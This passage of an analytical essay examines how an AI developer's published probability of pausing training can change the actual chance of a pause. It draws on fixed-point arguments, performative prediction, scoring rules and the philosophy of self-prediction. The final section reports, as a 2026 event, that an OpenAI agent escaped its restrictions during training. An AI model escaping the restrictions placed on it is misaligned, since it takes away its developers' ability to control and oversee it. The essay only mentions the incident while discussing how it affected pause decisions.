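2. If the company announces 0%, d is zero or more, because r can't be negative.
3. If the company announces 100%, d is zero or less, because r can't be above 1.
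4. If r is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then d is continuous too. It can't get from zero or more to zero or less without equaling zero somewhere, and at that figure r(q) = q.

The proof doesn't show how to find the figure, or whether there is only one. If each extra point in the announcement always adds less than one point to the true chance, there is exactly one. Otherwise there may be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each equal the resulting chance of a run. But 60% is unstable. If the newspaper published 50% instead, the chance would be about 48%, and repeatedly correcting the forecast would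 move it toward 10%.

The proof also depends on continuity. The regulators in the table all change their minds at exactly 50%, which is unlikely. If their thresholds were spread between 40% and 60%, the true chance might fall steadily from 70% to 10% over that range, and an announcement of 47.5% would then be self-consistent. That figure would be hard to use, though, because each percentage point of error in the announcement would move the true chance three points in the opposite direction. If Developer A rounded up to 50%, the true chance would be 40%.

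*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) uses a model of markets under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster who makes many announcements can stay accurate on average despite the jump by randomizing. Suppose a company faces the regulators who all change at 50%, and it announces 49% about two thirds of the time and 50% the rest. It has a 70% chance of pausing after announcing 49% and a 10% chance after announcing 50%. Over many announcements, the average figure and the share followed by a pause would both be about 49%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn such a strategy efficiently from experience, however abruptly people respond.

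This would satisfy only a lenient judge. Someone who looked only at the 49% announcements would find that 70% of them led to a pause. Developer A publishes one figure a year, and each figure would be wrong by at least 20 points.

### Finding the figure by revision

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem when a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if its predictions are the best available for the outcomes that follow from using it. For a single probability judged by squared error, this means that the figure is self-consistent,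 so it equals the probability of the event once the figure has been announced.

Companies commonly deal with predictions that change outcomes by retraining the model on new data whenever its predictions go wrong. Perdomo and colleagues found that this converges to a stable model if outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

Developer A could do something similar by repeatedly replacing its figure with the probability that the figure would produce. Starting from 40%, the four responses give these sequences:

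- Reinforcing: 40%, 30%, 25%, 22.5%, and so on down to 20%.
- Opposing: 40%, 10%, 25%, 17.5%, 21.25%, alternating above and below 20% but getting closer.
- Rivals follow: 40%, 10%, and then 10% forever. Starting from 60%, the sequence would go to 70% and stay there.
- Regulators relax: 40%, 70%, 10%, 70%, 10%, without ever settling.

Developer A can observe only whether it paused, not these probabilities. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability, but only over a long series of predictions. A company that publishes one figure a year would have to revise that figure before publishing it. Its managers could estimate the chance of a pause if they announced 40%, then estimate it again as if they had announced that answer, and repeat this until the estimate matched the announced figure. The accuracy of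 the result would depend on how well they guessed other people's responses.

### When accuracy scores reward the wrong figure

Rewarding accuracy is one way to encourage an honest figure. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a pause as 1 and no pause as 0, so lower scores are better. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who can't influence the event get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

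That guarantee fails if the forecast affects the event. In the reinforcing response, the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.3q. If Developer A announces the self-consistent 20%, its expected error is 0.16. If it announces 0%, its expected error falls to 0.10, the lowest possible, even though the true chance is then 10%.

The expected error is the sum of the forecast's inaccuracy, (q − r)², and the event's unpredictability, r(1 − r), which is greatest when the chance is 50%. If Developer A announces 0%, inaccuracy rises by 0.01 but unpredictability falls from 0.16 to 0.09. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster in this position gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict. They suggest that this could also explain human overconfidence, if confident people are more likely to succeed.

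The bias can also go the other way. In the opposing response, where a higher announced figure makes a pause less likely, the best-scoring announcement is 27.5%, which overstates the true chance of about 16%. The higher figure scores better because it makes it easier to predict that no pause will happen.

If people responded more strongly, the honest figure could get the worst score. If r(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, for example, the self-consistent figure is 50%, with an expected error of 0.25, while announcing either 0% or 100% gives 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same problem in machine learning, where methods that look for stable models can converge to the one with the greatest error. Perdomo likewise shows that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

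When rivals follow, a forecaster could honestly announce either 10% or 70%, because each would be the true probability once announced. The expected error is 0.09 for 10% and 0.21 for 70%, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would announce 10%. Rivals would then race, and the chance of a pause would be 60 percentage points lower than if the forecaster had announced 70%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, there are situations in which only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more than five or ten percentage points were common.

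They also found a partial remedy for forecasts with two outcomes, such as pause or no pause. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring figure as close as desired to the true chance. But the rewards become extremely uneven. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, such as no pause, a short pause and a long pause, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

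Prediction markets could do better when each trader has little influence on the overall forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price should then end up close to a self-consistent figure, because no trader can profit much by steering the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters. If Developer A were scored against a competitor's forecast of the same pause, making the pause easier to predict would help both of them, so neither would gain an advantage.

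Nobody currently rewards Developer A for accurate forecasts. If commentators tracked its forecasts and praised it for small errors, it would have a mild incentive to announce a low probability of pausing and then avoid pausing.

### Forecasting or deciding?

Suppose Developer A's managers know that rivals will follow a figure of 50% or more. They can't use evidence about their company to decide between publishing 10% and 70%, because either would be right if they published it. They have to choose on some other basis, so the choice looks less like a forecast.

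In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting what you will do, which rests on evidence, from deciding what to do, which rests on reasons for acting. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent plays better, or decide to lose it because you see some advantage in losing. By this test, managers who publish a 70% chance of pausing because they want rivals to hold back are deciding what to announce. They have not decided whether to pause, since the figure leaves a 30% chance that they will continue. Once they have published it, the 70% is also an accurate forecast.

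The philosopher David Velleman thinks ordinary decisions resemble this. He takes an intention to be a belief that makes itself true. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, quotes Velleman's definition of epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong." In an example Velleman adapts from Elizabeth Anscombe, a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient there because the doctor said so. The doctor could have named any of several places and been right.

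When rivals follow, Developer A has this freedom over just two figures. It can't announce 40% and be right.

Fernandes objects that a belief like this may be justified once someone holds it, but that this doesn't justify forming it. She thinks Velleman's account relies on an unexplained ability to believe things at will. Velleman also compares an intention to telling a waiter "I'll have the salad", which is both an order and a prediction. Another critic answers that the order and the prediction are logically distinct, and that the prediction presupposes the order. Similarly, if Developer A publishes a 70% likelihood of pausing, regulators can rely on the figure only because announcing it persuades rivals to hold back.

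#### Can someone who is deciding give a probability?

Some philosophers doubt that people can usefully assign a probability to doing something while they are deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities play no role in decisions, because decisions depend on how much you like each option and its results. Levi (2007) agrees in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calling these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

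One argument concerns bets, which economists and philosophers often use to measure belief. Suppose one manager has sole power to decide whether Developer A pauses, and she prefers to continue. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the company continues. She should be willing to pay anything up to $100, because she can continue and collect. The price she would pay therefore reflects her preference, not how likely she thought the company was to continue.

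In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz examines this argument critically. In a passage that Levi quotes, he points out that someone who doubts she will go through with an act may be wary of betting on it. Levi replies that in his example, buying the ticket and continuing is a single option entirely within her control, and that if she doubts she will follow through, she is in a different situation.

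Levi also argues that if a rational person uses probabilities for her own options to calculate fair bets, she must be certain that she will choose one of the best options. If the manager thinks continuing is best, then pausing is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to choose. Levi therefore advises against assigning these probabilities, though he accepts that doing so isn't incoherent in itself.

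Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects both arguments. He thinks bets are a poor measure of belief when they interfere with the event being bet on. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he might lie awake worrying. He also points out that rational people needn't be certain that they will act rationally. Even if they are certain, they may not yet have worked out which option is best.

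Hájek adds that if you refuse to give a probability for your own choice, you can't give one for anything that depends on it. If Developer A's managers can't say how likely they are to stop the largest run, they can't say how likely the computers are to stand idle, which their finance department needs to know. Fernandes, though sympathetic to part of Levi's view, similarly argues that people can usefully estimate what they will decide from how committed they feel, and make other plans accordingly.

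Hájek has the better case, at least for an announcement like Developer A's. Spohn and Levi show that you can't use a probability for your own choice to decide what to choose, but outsiders want it for a different purpose. Most of Developer A's uncertainty is also about test results it hasn't seen. In January its managers are mainly forecasting a choice they will consider in the autumn, and Levi allows people to assign probabilities to actions they aren't currently deliberating about.

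*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes an argument that reasoning of the form "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. This is a useful warning about how managers might later use the announced probability. A manager who says "we told everyone that a pause was unlikely, so we should continue" is making this mistake, unless she means that pausing would damage the company's reputation for consistency, which would be a real drawback.

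A self-forecast can also serve as an excuse. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) considers someone who doesn't call his mother on Mother's Day because he predicts that he would say something cruel. Not calling may be sensible, but his prediction is somewhat evasive, since he could call and be kind. Developer A's managers would be similarly evasive if they refused to plan for a pause because they would probably never agree to one.

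Hieronymi explains the mistake with two examples. Someone with a genetic condition might have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of hers could change, so she can only plan around it. But you can be certain that you will marry your partner even though it depends entirely on your decision. The chance that Developer A will pause depends partly on what its managers decide, so they would be wrong to treat 20% like the chance of an illness.

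### When the spokesman doesn't decide

A company can separate the people who forecast from the people who decide. Suppose a pause needs four votes on Developer A's seven-member board. Three members favor it, two oppose it, and two are undecided, each equally likely to vote either way, independently of the other. A staff analyst can put the chance of a pause at 75%, since it fails only if both undecided members vote against it.

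An undecided member who follows Levi's advice can't say that the pause is 75% likely, because she has no probability for her own vote. She can say that the pause is certain if she votes for it and 50% likely if she doesn't. Hájek would let her give the 75% figure too. He thinks the ban on predicting your own choices is especially implausible for groups, which deliberate and hold beliefs but have no first-person experience of doing so.

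An analyst who has no part in the decision can give an ordinary forecast, and the board can accept it and still deliberate. Hieronymi describes someone who hasn't decided whether to adopt a child but trusts a close friend's prediction that she will. She can decide without forgetting the prediction, and she may find it more convincing as she comes to see the reasons for adopting.

But the separation breaks down if rivals follow the published figure. An analyst choosing between 10% and 70% would then be deciding whether competitors race, and probably has no authority to do that. The board would have to choose, or at least approve, the figure. The company could instead publish both numbers and say what rivals would have to do for each to be right. This would be more informative, but it would look more like an offer to competitors, which carries antitrust risks.

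### How to measure the response

Managers who want a self-consistent figure need to know r(q), which nobody has measured for an AI developer. It is hard to measure because a company publishes one figure at a time, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had published another.

Comparing announcements doesn't show whether they affect the chance of a pause, because a worrying test result may lead a company both to announce a high figure and to pause. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, discuss this problem in machine learning, where predictions usually depend entirely on the same facts that influence the outcome. They identify three situations in which researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of those facts. Two could apply to Developer A, whose predictions might be partly random or limited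 to discrete values. In either case, someone has to record the predictions.

If companies rounded their published figures to the nearest ten percent, those with a private estimate of 24% would publish 20%, and those with an estimate of 26% would publish 30%. Without the announcements, the two groups should be almost equally likely to pause, so any large difference in how often they paused would probably be an effect of the announcements.

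A randomized trial would be more convincing, but a company could hardly publish false figures at random, particularly if laws against misleading the public cover its statements about risk. It could randomly choose whether to publish an honest figure or say nothing, but there are too few developers for such a trial. If publishing raised the chance of a pause within a year from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 company-years with a published figure and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. Five developers would take more than a century to provide that much data.

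Measuring each audience's response separately is more practical, and political scientists have done this with opinion polls. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, a survey experiment, found that voters were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining, but found no sympathy vote for parties that were losing. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are. Researchers could tell some AI engineers that an employer had a 5% chance of pausing and others that it had a 40% chance, then ask whether they would accept a job there. They could ask legislative staff about a bill in the same way. Rival executives would be harder to recruit and would have more reason to disguise their answers.

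A real announcement would move the price in a prediction market, but the change would mix two effects. Suppose traders put the chance of a pause at 15%, and the price rises to 25% when Developer A publishes its figure. Traders may have learned that the company was already more willing to pause than they thought, or they may expect the announcement itself to make a pause more likely.

The company's managers could help separate these effects because they already know what the announcement reveals. Before publication, each could write down in a sealed record how likely a pause would be if the company announced nothing, 10%, 20% or 40%. Their answers would give a rough estimate of r(q) and show which figures they thought would be wrong once announced. They could answer again a month after the announcement, having seen how people responded. They might misjudge their rivals, but their errors would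 be on record.

An accurate record wouldn't show how much the announcements influenced the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a forecaster discovers a pattern, from steering, in which the forecast moves people toward the outcome. If Developer A announced 5% every year and never paused, it might have predicted its own behavior well, or its low figure might have encouraged rivals to race until Developer A felt unable to pause.

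### Why the events of 2026 don't settle it

No frontier developer published a numerical probability of pausing in 2026, so there is no announced probability q to compare with what happened. Developers' verbal statements can't be used instead because they are too closely tied to other events.

In September OpenAI said that it expected to "hit pause" again, and on September 28 it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pressure to act consistently with that statement may have contributed. But OpenAI made the statement after one of its agents had escaped its restrictions during training, and an incident like that could make a company both expect more pauses and be more careful about its next release. It is also unclear whether OpenAI halted work in August because it had pledged to pause at the "Critical" level of risk, since it might have stopped the same work for safety reasons without the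 pledge.

Anthropic lowered its implied likelihood of pausing in February, then paused some training in the summer and delayed a pretraining run in November. More capable models and two alarming security incidents are a simpler explanation for these halts than the announcement itself. Still, the record also seems to fit the opposing response, in which announcing a lower likelihood makes a company pause more. Anthropic's old policy implied a much longer stop than either halt, so they don't show whether the chance of that kind of pause rose or fell.
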